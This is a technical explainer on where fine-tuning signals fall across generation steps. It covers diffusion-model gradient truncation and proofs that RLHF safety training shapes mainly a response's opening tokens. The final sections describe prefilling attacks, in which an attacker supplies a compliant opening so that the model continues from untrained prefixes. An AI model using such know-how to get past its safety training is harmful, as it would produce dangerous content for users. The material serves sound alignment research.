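# How the Locality of Optimization Pressure Limits Which Behaviors Fine-Tuning Can Change

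## How a training signal reaches the steps of a generated output

Generative AI models build their outputs in steps. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, while a diffusion image model starts from random noise and cleans it up over a few dozen passes. Developers first pretrain a base model on a very large collection of text or images. They then train it further, or fine-tune it, on much less data so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or draws more attractive pictures. Fine-tuning corrects the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, but the correction often comes through only some of the steps. Researchers sometimes arrange this on purpose in image models, but in safety-trained chatbots it was mostly unplanned. This unevenness is called "locality of optimization pressure", and the worry is that behavior that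 depends on the other steps stays as pretraining left it.

### Text and images as chains

A language model takes a prompt x and the part of the response already written, the prefix, and gives a probability to every possible next token. With y_t for the token at position t and y_{<t} for the prefix before it, the probability of a whole response is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

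The model, with weights θ, draws one token, appends it to the prefix and runs again. It cannot remove a token, though it can later contradict what it wrote. Early tokens therefore influence much of what follows. For example, a response that opens with "Sure, here is" gives the model a different prefix to continue from than one that opens with "I'm sorry".

Diffusion models also generate their output in a chain of steps, but each step covers the whole image. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps. The process starts from pure noise, x_T. At each step, the network estimates the noise from the current noisy image, the prompt and the step number, and the sampler uses that estimate to produce a slightly cleaner image. The last step produces the finished image, x_0.

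Denoising steps differ in what they mainly change, though any step could in principle alter anything in the picture. Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, measured this in three recent image models. At every step, they computed the model's prediction of the finished image and scored how well it matched the prompt. The score rose steeply at first, then began to level off 11% of the way through denoising for SD3.5-Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. By then, the predicted images already showed the main layout. *ReCAST* (2026), another method for tuning image models on rewards, likewise treats high-noise steps as fixing the composition and low-noise steps as refining local detail.

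### What fine-tuning sends back

Training moves a model's weights in small updates to lower a loss or raise a reward. The direction of each update comes from the gradient, which lists how fast the loss or reward would change if each weight moved slightly. Because the loss or reward depends on an output generated in steps, the gradient is a sum of contributions, one through each step. The training signal at a step is that step's contribution to the gradient.

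Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, with the loss

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each token of the example answer has its own term in this sum. The prefix in each term comes from the example, not from the model's own output.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices: a second network that gives a whole response a single score, r(x, y). The language model then writes responses of its own, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

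$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q agree, and it grows as P puts weight on outcomes to which Q assigns low probability. RLHF uses it as a penalty, with weight β, to keep the model near a reference model, usually the SFT model that training started from. A larger β keeps the model closer. The divergence between two models' whole responses is the sum of their per-token divergences, averaged over the prefixes that the tuned model writes. Training can therefore concentrate most of the divergence that the penalty allows at a few positions and barely change the others.

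Drawing a token is a discrete choice, so no gradient passes through it from the reward back to the weights. RLHF gets round this with an update that the RLHF Book, an online textbook, gives in one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes token y_t more likely, and Ψ_t is a score for how well the response turned out. In the simplest version, every token gets the same score because the reward is for the whole response. This would seem to spread the signal evenly from the first token to the last.

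Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and without sampling during training. It takes pairs made of a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l. For each response it computes, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the model in training makes it than the reference model does:

$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

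Training then minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\right]\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it weighs a pair more heavily when the model currently ranks it the wrong way round.

For images, the training signal can take a more direct route because pixel values are continuous. If the reward is a differentiable function, such as a network that rates how attractive a picture is, the gradient can run from the reward back through all the denoising steps, as in Clark and colleagues' method. Other methods, including Yu and Lu's, add randomness to denoising steps, treat each step as an action and apply the same kind of update as for text.

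### Five reasons why a step may get little signal

Designers sometimes limit which steps the training signal reaches. In one variant of their method, Clark and colleagues placed a stop-gradient in the chain, an operation that passes the image forward unchanged but lets no gradient back through it, so the reward trained the model through only the last K of the 50 steps. With K = 1, the reward directly reached only the final step. They did this because gradients through long chains tended to explode, and the truncated versions also learned faster and ended with better scores. Yu and Lu's training objective instead covers just two consecutive steps per image, drawn from an early range that they set separately for each model, because the layout forms there.

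Masking routinely does something similar to text. During SFT, developers leave the user's words out of the loss so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them. For conversations with several turns, the RLHF Book describes one common option that computes the loss only on the final reply. The assistant's earlier replies then serve only as context, unless the developer also splits the conversation into several training examples, each ending at a different reply. Freezing weights is a related restriction. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Clark and colleagues used, leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. Every step can still contribute to the training signal, but that signal can change the model only in ways those matrices can express.

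A step may also come too late to affect the reward. Suppose a grader counts any response that opens with "I can't help with that" as harmless, regardless of what follows. Training on a single sampled response still raises or lowers the probability of the later tokens along with the rest. Averaged over many samples, these changes cancel because every possible next token leads to the same score. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves this in general for tokens beyond the harm horizon, the position after which nothing can change whether a response counts as harmful. Those tokens contribute exactly zero to the expected gradient of harm. Where such a point falls depends on the reward. *ReCAST* notes that a reward for matching the prompt can already grade an image once the rough layout exists, while a reward for fine detail provides little information until the image is nearly clean.

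A correct token that the model already predicts with near-certainty also gets little training signal. After "the United States of", a language model puts almost all its probability on "America". In SFT, the gradient on the correct token's raw score is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so at 99% it is only a hundredth of its maximum. In reinforcement learning, the model rarely writes anything else there, so there is usually no alternative whose reward can be compared. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) applies this to safety training. Where the prefix already implies the continuation, SFT and DPO gradients at late positions are small from the first update onward, so the model's late tokens remain close to the base model's.

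*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, ranked tokens by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is at that point, and computed the gradient from only the top 20%. Performance did not fall, and on some benchmarks it rose. Training on only the other 80% reduced performance substantially, so most of the useful signal came from about one token in five. In SFT, however, certainty weakens the signal only when the training text matches the model's prediction. If the text contains a token to which the model gave a very low probability, the gradient there is large, however confident the model was.

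The last reason is that training may never bring the model to the prefix in question. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, point out that RLHF scores only responses the model produces. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never starts with "Sure, here's a detailed guide", so training hardly ever penalizes what it would write next. SFT data has the same gap, because people do not naturally write examples that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. A grader could easily tell a response that stops after one harmful sentence from one that continues to a full recipe, but training samples almost never get that far. DPO is less affected because its rejected responses can contain harmful prefixes, though the predictable text that follows them still produces only small gradients. Qi and colleagues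 call the outcome shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response.

These causes can overlap, but they need different fixes. A designer can move a cut or remove a mask by changing a line of code. Fixing a settled reward requires a different reward, and reaching an unvisited prefix requires training data that starts from it.

### A step without a signal can still change

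It would be easy to conclude that steps without a signal stay as they were. They need not, because there is only one set of weights. The same network computes the first token and the five-hundredth, and the same network removes noise at step 50 and at step 1. If the signal through one step moves the weights by Δθ, then the log-probability of a token at any other position u changes by roughly

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_u \mid x, y_{<u}) \cdot \Delta\theta$$

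This product is zero only if the update does not affect what the network computes at u. There is little reason to expect an exact zero, because the network reuses the same weights at every step. The resulting changes at u are called spillover.

Clark and colleagues found that training an image model through only the last denoising step "affects the whole sampling chain". Because LoRA's added matrices can be switched off after training, they could generate images with the matrices active for only the last 2, 10 or 30 of the 50 steps, and then for all 50. If training had changed only the end of the process, activating the matrices for the last two steps would have produced the full effect, but it did not. When the researchers instead switched the matrices on early and off later, they found that the early steps mattered too. A reward that reaches only the stage of fine detail can therefore still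 influence the composition.

Young makes the same distinction for text, cautioning that the zero-gradient result describes "where training pressure is applied, not where behavior changes". In an appendix to the proof, Young divides the change at each position into a functional part, driven by the training signal at that position, and an incidental part, caused by signals at other positions through the shared weights. Past the harm horizon, only the incidental part remains. In Young's analysis, this part is uncorrelated with harm, so a tuned model could differ visibly from its base model late in a response and be no safer there.

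Later text can also change while the model's later probabilities stay put. If training makes a refusal the likely opening, the rest of the response will usually be harmless too, because the base model already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue. Qi and colleagues found that untuned models mostly carry on safely when someone supplies the refusal for them. To tell the two kinds of change apart, one has to give both models the same prefix and compare their next-token probabilities, which is what per-token KL divergence does:

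$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A behavior in a fine-tuned model may have changed because a signal reached the steps it depends on, stayed as pretraining left it, or changed by accident because training moved weights in response to a signal at some other step. We can largely predict from the training design which steps receive a signal, but only tests of the tuned model can show what happened at the rest.

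## What is lost when the gradient is cut: the mathematics of truncated chains

A stop-gradient removes some denoising steps' terms from the gradient and leaves the other terms unchanged. The harm this does depends on how the steps are linked, through the image each step passes to the next and through the weights they all share. The mathematics below applies to images and other continuous outputs, but not to text, where choosing a token blocks the gradient.

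### The full gradient as a sum over steps

Number the steps downwards, so that step N comes first and step 1 comes last. Each step turns the current image into a slightly cleaner one:

$$x_{t-1} = f_t(x_t, \theta)$$

The weights θ affect the result in two ways. They determine what step t does to the image it receives, and through the earlier steps they have already shaped that image. Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *EasyTune*, a method for models that generate human motion from text, write this as

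$$\frac{dx_{t-1}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial \theta} + J_t \, \frac{dx_t}{d\theta}, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_t}$$

J_t is a Jacobian, a matrix that lists how a small change in each part of the incoming image changes each part of the outgoing one. Applying the formula again and again, back to the starting noise, gives the full gradient of the reward r:

$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} = \nabla r(x_0) \sum_{t=1}^{N} \left(J_1 J_2 \cdots J_{t-1}\right) \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial \theta}$$

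With three steps, and B_t as shorthand for ∂f_t/∂θ, the sum is

$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} = \nabla r(x_0) \left[B_1 + J_1 B_2 + J_1 J_2 B_3\right]$$

The last step's term has no Jacobian because that step produces the finished image. A change at the first step passes through both later steps before it affects the reward, so the first step's term has two Jacobians. In a chain of 50 steps, it would have 49.

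Now place a stop-gradient on x_K, the image that enters step K, as Clark and colleagues did. For the purpose of training, J_K is now zero. Every term from step K+1 back to step N contains J_K, so all of them vanish:

$$g_K = \nabla r(x_0) \sum_{t=1}^{K} \left(J_1 J_2 \cdots J_{t-1}\right) \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial \theta}$$

In the three-step chain, K = 2 leaves B_1 + J_1B_2, and K = 1 leaves only B_1. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result in terms of the steps, with the last K receiving the reward's full guidance and the others receiving none.

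### Why developers cut the chain

One reason to cut the gradient is memory. To compute the gradient, a computer needs the network's intermediate results from every step it backpropagates through. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, put ordinary training of Stable Diffusion at about 20 GB for one image at a time, and training through the whole chain at about 1 TB. They reduced the 1 TB to 15 GB. Training only LoRA matrices halved the requirement, and gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed, accounted for most of the remaining reduction. Memory is therefore not an absolute barrier, but computing time is still a problem. According to *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026), backpropagating through 50 steps makes each training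 iteration require about 50 times as much computation as a standard one.

The other reason is the product of Jacobians. Suppose that each Jacobian simply multiplied the signal by 1.1. After 49 of them, the signal would be about 107 times as large. If each multiplied it by 0.9, less than 1% would be left. Real Jacobians are matrices that stretch some directions and shrink others, but the same compounding occurs. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, write them out for flow matching models, close relatives of diffusion models in which the network predicts a velocity v, the direction in which the image should move. Each Jacobian is then

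$$J_t = I - h_t \frac{\partial v_\theta(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where I is the identity matrix and h_t is the size of the step. With small steps, each matrix is close to the identity, yet the product can still grow or shrink exponentially with the length of the chain.

Researchers have seen gradients both explode and vanish. Clark and colleagues' gradients exploded, and *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gradient grew rapidly when training went through about 15 steps or more. In the motion model that Tan and colleagues studied, the product instead shrank towards zero, so even the full gradient barely trained the early steps. Removing a stop-gradient therefore does not guarantee that a useful signal reaches the start of the chain.

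### Bias, and how to remove it

A gradient estimate is biased if its average over many samples differs from the true gradient. Truncation causes bias because the same terms are missing every time, and neither larger batches nor a smaller learning rate restores them. How much this matters depends on the size of the missing terms. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a method for tuning video models, calls its truncated gradient biased and measures the effect of K. The overall score rose from 53.16 with K = 1 to 54.36, 55.05 and 55.38 with K = 2, 3 and 4, while peak memory grew from 56 to 75 GB. The last gain was close to the normal variation between runs. This suggests that extending the gradient by one more step soon brings little improvement, but the test stopped at K = 4, so it did not measure what much earlier steps would have added.

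Before diffusion models, the same problem arose in recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Developers have long trained these networks by cutting the sequence into blocks and backpropagating only within each block. *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2017) gives a small example in which this fails badly. A single parameter sends a signal to a row of 23 agents, and at every time step each agent passes part of its state to its left-hand neighbor. The goal is to bring the leftmost agent to a target value. Raising the parameter has a positive effect on that agent through the nearest ten agents and a larger negative effect through the other 13, but the negative effect takes longer to arrive.

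Training with blocks of 10 steps diverged, as expected. More surprisingly, blocks of 100 steps diverged too, and only blocks of 200 worked. Short blocks fail because the gradient cannot cross the start of a block. For losses early in a block, it therefore covers only the few time steps leading up to them, where the positive effect dominates. With blocks of 100, there were still enough of these losses to give the overall gradient the wrong sign.

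Tallec and Ollivier's remedy is to cut at random points and compensate for the cuts. Let c be the probability of cutting a given link in the chain. Whenever the link survives, the algorithm multiplies the gradient passing through it by 1/(1−c). On average, the link then carries exactly what it would carry without any cuts:

$$c \cdot 0 + (1-c) \cdot \frac{1}{1-c} = 1$$

Doing this at every link makes every term correct on average, however far back it lies. With c = 0.1, for example, a term that has to cross 20 links survives 12% of the time and is multiplied by about eight when it does. In the task with the 23 agents, this method converged in all five runs with an average block length of only 16.

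Random truncation makes the gradient noisier, because a few rare, heavily weighted chains carry the long-range information. Tallec and Ollivier limit this noise by making a cut less likely the longer a block has already run, so that the weights grow polynomially rather than exponentially. The benefit was small on real text. When predicting the next character in a standard English dataset, their method reached a test error of 1.40 bits per character, compared with 1.43 for ordinary truncation. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also finds that random truncation works not much better than ordinary truncation in practice, probably in part because going back a limited number of steps is enough to capture most dependencies.

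Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019) show in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* that if the gradient terms shrink geometrically with distance, a developer can choose a truncation length that keeps the bias below a set tolerance. For example, if the terms have the same sign and each is 0.8 times the size of the one nearer the end, cutting after 20 steps loses about 1% of the total. This guarantee does not apply where the terms grow with distance, as in Clark and colleagues' image model.

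AlignProp, a method by Prabhudesai and colleagues, brought random truncation to image models. For each update, it draws the truncation length K at random between 0 and 50, citing Tallec and Ollivier, but its formula has no compensating weights. A term t steps from the end therefore survives with a probability of roughly 1 − t/50, so steps in the middle contribute about half the time and the first step almost never does. AlignProp's gradient is biased too, because random lengths alone still favor short-range terms, as Tallec and Ollivier had warned, but most early steps do get some signal.

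Truncating the gradient biases it but can still be useful. When Prabhudesai and colleagues used the full gradient, their model soon produced the same image for every prompt, so they truncated the gradient to prevent this. A more accurate gradient raises the reward more effectively, but this helps only to the extent that the reward measures what the developer wants. Lee and colleagues compared gradient estimates on a two-dimensional problem with a known correct answer. When computation was limited, estimates that judged the result from partway along the chain could be more accurate than unbiased ones that ran to the end, because they were less noisy.

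### A worked example: layout and texture

A chain of two steps is enough to show what truncation can do to the trained model. The first step sets the layout of an image, a number L. The second step sets its texture, T, and passes the layout on unchanged. Both numbers should equal 1, so the loss is

$$(L-1)^2 + (T-1)^2$$

Before training, L = T = 0 and the loss is 2. Suppose first that each step has its own weight. A stop-gradient between the two steps blocks the signal to the first, so training moves T to 1 and leaves L at 0. This lowers the loss to 1 without making either step worse, whereas the full gradient would have brought the loss to 0.

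Now let both steps use a single weight w, with T = w and L = −0.5w. Any change that improves the texture now moves the layout the wrong way. The full gradient has one term for each step:

$$\underbrace{2(w-1)}_{\text{second step}} + \underbrace{(0.5w+1)}_{\text{first step}} = 2.5w - 1$$

The full gradient reaches zero at w = 0.4, where the loss is at its minimum of 1.80. The truncated gradient keeps only 2(w−1), which reaches zero at w = 1, where the texture is perfect but the layout is −0.5 and the loss is 2.25, worse than before training. As w rises from 0, the loss falls until w = 0.4, then climbs and passes its starting value at w = 0.8. Between 0.4 and 1, the truncated gradient has the wrong sign, as in Tallec and Ollivier's example.

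The effect of sharing depends on how the weight links the two steps. If L = +0.5w instead, improving the texture also improves the layout, and truncated training ends with a loss of 0.25. This is lower than its loss with separate weights, even though the first step again received no signal.

| Weights | Truncated gradient: L, T, loss | Full gradient: L, T, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0, 1, 1.00 | 1, 1, 0.00 |
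| Shared, L = −0.5w | −0.5, 1, 2.25 | −0.2, 0.4, 1.80 |
| Shared, L = +0.5w | 0.5, 1, 0.25 | 0.6, 1.2, 0.20 |

Leaving a step out of training limits only what later steps cannot compensate for. In the example with separate weights, the loss stayed at 1 because the second step could not alter the layout. If that step could also add a correction s to the layout, training it alone would set s = 1 and bring the loss to 0. The limit therefore depends on how much the trained steps can still change. In a flow matching model with 50 equal steps, each step moves the image by only a fiftieth of the predicted velocity, so the last step would need an extreme prediction to move an object across the picture. Consistent with this, *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained only through late steps kept layouts similar to those of the pretrained model.

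The second lesson is that when weights are shared, training one part also changes the untouched part, whether or not that change improves the reward. The layout got worse with L = −0.5w because no term in the truncated gradient measured the harm, and it improved with L = +0.5w only by luck. Clark and colleagues' finding that training the last step changed the whole sampling chain therefore shows that spillover occurs, but not that it will help with a different reward or model. A real network has many millions of weights and can often change one step while barely affecting another, so its behavior should usually be somewhere between the case of separate weights and that of a single shared weight.

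### Cutting the network's input instead

Truncation removes a step's whole contribution, but a stop-gradient can also go in a different place. In Wu and colleagues' notation, one denoising step is

$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t \, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \text{noise}$$

The numbers a_t and b_t belong to the sampler and stay fixed, ε_θ is the network, and some samplers add no noise. The current image appears twice on the right: once multiplied by a plain number, and once as the network's input. The Jacobian has two parts to match:

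$$J_t = a_t I + b_t \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Cutting by step sets the whole of J_K to zero. Wu and colleagues' method, DRTune, puts the stop-gradient only on the network's input, and does so at every step. This removes the second part of each Jacobian and keeps the first, so the gradient becomes

$$\nabla r(x_0) \sum_{t=1}^{N} \left(a_1 a_2 \cdots a_{t-1}\right) b_t \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\partial \theta}$$

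Every step, including the first, keeps a term in the gradient. A product of known numbers replaces the long product of matrices, leaving a linear path from the reward back to the early steps. This replacement also makes the terms independent of one another, so a developer can compute a few and skip the rest. DRTune trains a few evenly spaced steps in each update and randomly varies the starting point, so the signal can reach both early and late steps over training.

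This cut loses something else: the effect of an early change on what the network predicts later. Liang and colleagues isolate this effect in a chain of just two large steps, from noise level k to a lower level j and from there to the finished image. Let D_k and D_j be the derivatives of the predicted velocity with respect to the weights at the earlier and the later step. Let M be the derivative of the later prediction with respect to x_j, the image that enters the later step. Then

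$$\frac{dx_0}{d\theta} = -j\,D_j - (k-j)\,D_k + j(k-j)\,M D_k$$

The first two terms are the direct effects of the later and the earlier step, respectively. The last term, which Liang and colleagues call the nested gradient, is the network's response to the change that the earlier step makes to the image. A stop-gradient on x_j, the cut by step, would leave only the first term, while DRTune's cut leaves the first two.

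In the layout and texture example, the second step ignores the layout when it sets the texture. There is no nested term to lose, so cutting the network's input gives the full gradient and the best possible result. If the texture responds to the layout, the cut loses the nested term. With L = w and T = w − 0.5L, DRTune's cut treats L as a constant when it differentiates T, and training settles at a loss of 0.22, against 0.20 with the full gradient. The error is small because the response is weak. With T = w − 2L, training on the full gradient settles at w = 0, where the loss is 2. The cut gradient is −4 at every value of w, so training raises w forever and the loss grows without limit. Keeping a term for every step therefore does not guarantee that training converges if the steps interact strongly.

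One compromise is to shrink the nested term rather than delete it. Liang and colleagues' method, LeapAlign, multiplies the term by a factor α between 0 and 1, and α = 0.3 worked best in their tests. Wang and colleagues extend this to chains with many steps. Their formula has one direct term for each step the developer chooses to train, plus an optional nested term that passes through a single Jacobian. No long product of Jacobians can build up, so the gradient cannot explode in the usual way. In this formula, DRTune has several direct terms and no nested term, and methods that train only one late step have a single direct term.

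EasyTune, by Tan and colleagues, removes the links between steps altogether. It rewards each step separately and updates the weights one step at a time, so no gradient passes between steps. The reward must therefore be able to judge an unfinished output or a good guess at the finished one. Tan and colleagues consider this practical for human motion, which remains fairly easy to interpret when noisy, but harder for images. Rewarding each step separately also changes the goal of training, since the step that most improves an unfinished output need not lead to the best final one.

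## Proofs about where the training signal falls in a text

For text, the gradient has one term for each token instead of a chain of Jacobians. Two proofs from 2026 give conditions under which the terms for later tokens are small or exactly zero, although nothing in the basic design of RLHF, SFT or DPO obviously favors the opening. How far the proofs apply to real chatbots depends on their assumptions.

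### A response with two choices

Suppose a model receives a harmful request and complies with probability q, otherwise refusing. If it complies, it continues harmfully with probability r and otherwise writes something harmless. A refusal is always harmless, so the expected harm is qr.

Each probability comes from a logit, a raw score that training can raise or lower. Let q = σ(a) and r = σ(b), where σ is the logistic function. The gradients of the expected harm are then

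$$\frac{\partial (qr)}{\partial a} = q(1-q)\,r, \qquad \frac{\partial (qr)}{\partial b} = q\,r(1-r)$$

The signal at the opening is (1−q)/(1−r) times as large as the signal at the continuation.

With q = 0.7 and r = 0.95, the signals are 0.1995 and 0.0333, a ratio of 6 to 1, so training lowers q much faster than r. At q = 0.02 and the same r, they are 0.0186 and 0.00095, or about 20 to 1. Expected harm has fallen from 67% to 2%, so the model looks safe, but if someone forces it to begin by complying, the response is still harmful 95% of the time. In practice r would also fall a little, to about 0.93 if we follow both gradients in small steps until q reaches 0.02.

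At r = 0.95, the continuation gets a weak signal because it is nearly certain, so a small change to its logit barely changes its probability. Coming second does not by itself weaken the signal. With q = 0.7 and r = 0.5, the continuation gets a larger signal than the opening, 0.175 against 0.105. Once the model seldom complies, learning slows at both the opening and the continuation, because the factor q appears in both gradients.

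That factor is a general feature of reinforcement learning. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) writes the gradient as an average over the situations the model reaches. It measures how hard exploration is by comparing how often a situation occurs under the behavior of interest with how often it occurs in training. On that kind of measure, an attacker who always forces compliance produces the compliant prefix 50 times as often as a model with q = 0.02.

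### Young's proof, step by step

Young extends this reasoning to responses of any length. The objective is the RLHF one, written so that training lowers harm instead of raising a reward:

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Harm}(y)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Harm(y) is a fixed score between 0 and 1 for the complete response, and a larger λ puts more weight on avoiding harm. The prompt stays the same throughout.

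Let h_t be the expected harm after the model has written t tokens, if the model also writes the rest. In the example, h_0 is 0.665. The expected harm rises to 0.95 if the model complies and drops to 0 if it refuses, and the average of these, weighted by probability, is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.665. h_t is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value, because h_{t−1} is already an average over every token the model might write next.

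Now let Δ_t = h_t − h_{t−1} be the change that token t brings. The harm of a finished response is the starting estimate plus all the changes:

$$\text{Harm}(y) = h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t$$

Each change averages zero given the prefix before it, so changes at different positions are uncorrelated. The variance of harm therefore splits into one part per position. Young calls each part the harm information:

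$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_t^2\right], \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t = \mathrm{Var}\left(\text{Harm}(y)\right)$$

In the example with q = 0.7, the opening has I_1 = 0.190 and the continuation has I_2 = 0.033, so the opening accounts for 85% of the variance. At q = 0.02, it accounts for 95%.

The gradient follows from the same sum. At position t, RLHF multiplies the harm of the whole response by the direction that makes token y_t more likely, ∇log π(y_t). Over all the tokens the model might write there, this direction averages to zero, because raising some probabilities lowers others. Changes in harm from before position t are already fixed when the model chooses y_t, so their products with it average to zero too. Later changes average to zero whichever token the model chose. Only Δ_t is left, which gives

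$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Harm}(y)\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\left(h_t, \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

The covariance is taken over the possible next tokens after a given prefix. So although every token gets the same score, the average signal at a position depends on how much the choice of token there changes expected harm. For the continuation in the example, the covariance after compliance is r(1−r). Multiplying this by q, the probability that the model complies, gives qr(1−r), as before.

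In this notation, the harm horizon is the smallest k for which the first k tokens determine Harm(y). Young proves that the first k tokens determine Harm(y) exactly when I_t = 0 at every position after k. The zero-gradient theorem holds because, beyond the horizon, h_t takes the same value whatever the model writes next, and a constant has zero covariance with anything.

Where later tokens still affect harm a little, a bound applies instead. Write G_t for the contribution of position t to the gradient. Then

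$$\|G_t\| \le \sqrt{I_t \, F}$$

where F is an upper limit on the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to the weights. If I_t falls to a quarter, the largest possible signal halves. The bound does not work in reverse, because a position with high harm information can still get a weak signal. In the example it is exact at the opening. At the continuation with q = 0.02, it allows a signal of 0.0067, seven times the true value, because it underestimates how much rare compliance dilutes the average.

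### From the gradient to the trained model

Because a gradient describes only one update, Young estimates how the finished model differs from the base model when λ is small. At the minimum of the objective, the gradients of the harm term and the KL penalty cancel. Close to the base model, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in weights, so its gradient grows in proportion to that change. The change is therefore proportional to λG_t, and the divergence at position t is at most of order λ²I_t. In the two-choice model it is about λ²I_t/2 at both positions, so the opening accounts for 85% of the divergence, just as it does for the variance. Young offers this as the reason measured differences between tuned and base models shrink after the first few tokens.

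The derivation assumes that every position has parameters of its own, which is not true of a language model. In an appendix, Young therefore repeats it with shared weights. The change in the weights is now

$$\theta^* - \theta_{\text{base}} \approx -\lambda \, F_{\text{tot}}^{-1} \sum_{s} G_s$$

where F_tot adds up the Fisher information of all positions. This single change, which combines the signals from every position, produces the incidental changes, or spillover, described earlier.

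Under this version, a tuned model's next-token probabilities after a long harmful prefix should differ from the base model's, but the tuned model should be no more likely than the base model to recover (return to a safe answer). With separate parameters, the probabilities should not differ at all. Testing this prediction would require measuring both the per-token KL divergence and the probability of recovery at several depths. If the prediction is right, divergence late in a response is not evidence of deeper safety.

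However, the prediction does not follow from the proof. Young's result that incidental changes are uncorrelated with harm is true by definition, because nothing written beyond the horizon can affect harm. A tuned model that broke off every harmful answer with an apology would still satisfy the result. The proof does not rule out that training that makes "I cannot" more likely at the first token also makes it more likely at the fiftieth. Experiments are needed to show whether this spillover improves recovery.

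### Prefixes the model would never write

Every expectation in these theorems is over text the model itself produces. If a model complies once in a million attempts, the signal at the continuation is below one in a million, whether r is 0.95 or 0.05. A weak signal is therefore no evidence of what the model would do after a compliant opening, which depends on what the base model would have done and on spillover.

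In a prefilling attack, an attacker writes the first few tokens of the response and lets the model continue. A prefix such as "Sure, here is a detailed guide" ends before the harm horizon, because it contains no instructions yet and the model could still stop. The training signal there is weak but not zero, so the square-root bound applies rather than the zero-gradient theorem. Young instead explains the attack by saying that the attacker's tokens cover the horizon, so the model continues from a region where it received no training. But if those tokens determined the harm, nothing the model added would make any difference, and the attacker would gain nothing from running it.

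An exact horizon is also hard to find in ordinary text. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that a harmful response stays harmful whatever follows, which makes harm final, but only once the dangerous content has appeared. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) models refusal as an absorbing state, one that the model never leaves, but presents this as a goal for training. When Qi and colleagues began base models' responses with refusals, the models still produced harmful answers in 1% to 16% of cases, depending on the model and the wording. An early refusal makes harm much less likely but doesn't rule it out, so later tokens usually still carry a little information about harm.

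Young lists further limits. The harm score usually comes from a reward model, which may have its own horizon. If the reward model has learned mainly to recognize refusal phrases, training will stop distinguishing between responses sooner than it would with a careful human grader. The results also hold for one prompt at a time, so they do not cover conversations in which a model complies in one turn and refuses in the next.

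Starting reinforcement learning from a harmful prefix would make the model sample from the right point in the text, but the signal there might be too weak. Suppose that a model forced to comply continues harmfully 99.9% of the time. Almost every sample then earns the same bad score, and the signal, r(1−r), is only about 0.001. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou et al., 2023) proves more generally that, for any input, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. The expected gradient is therefore zero when every sample earns the same reward, even if that reward is bad.

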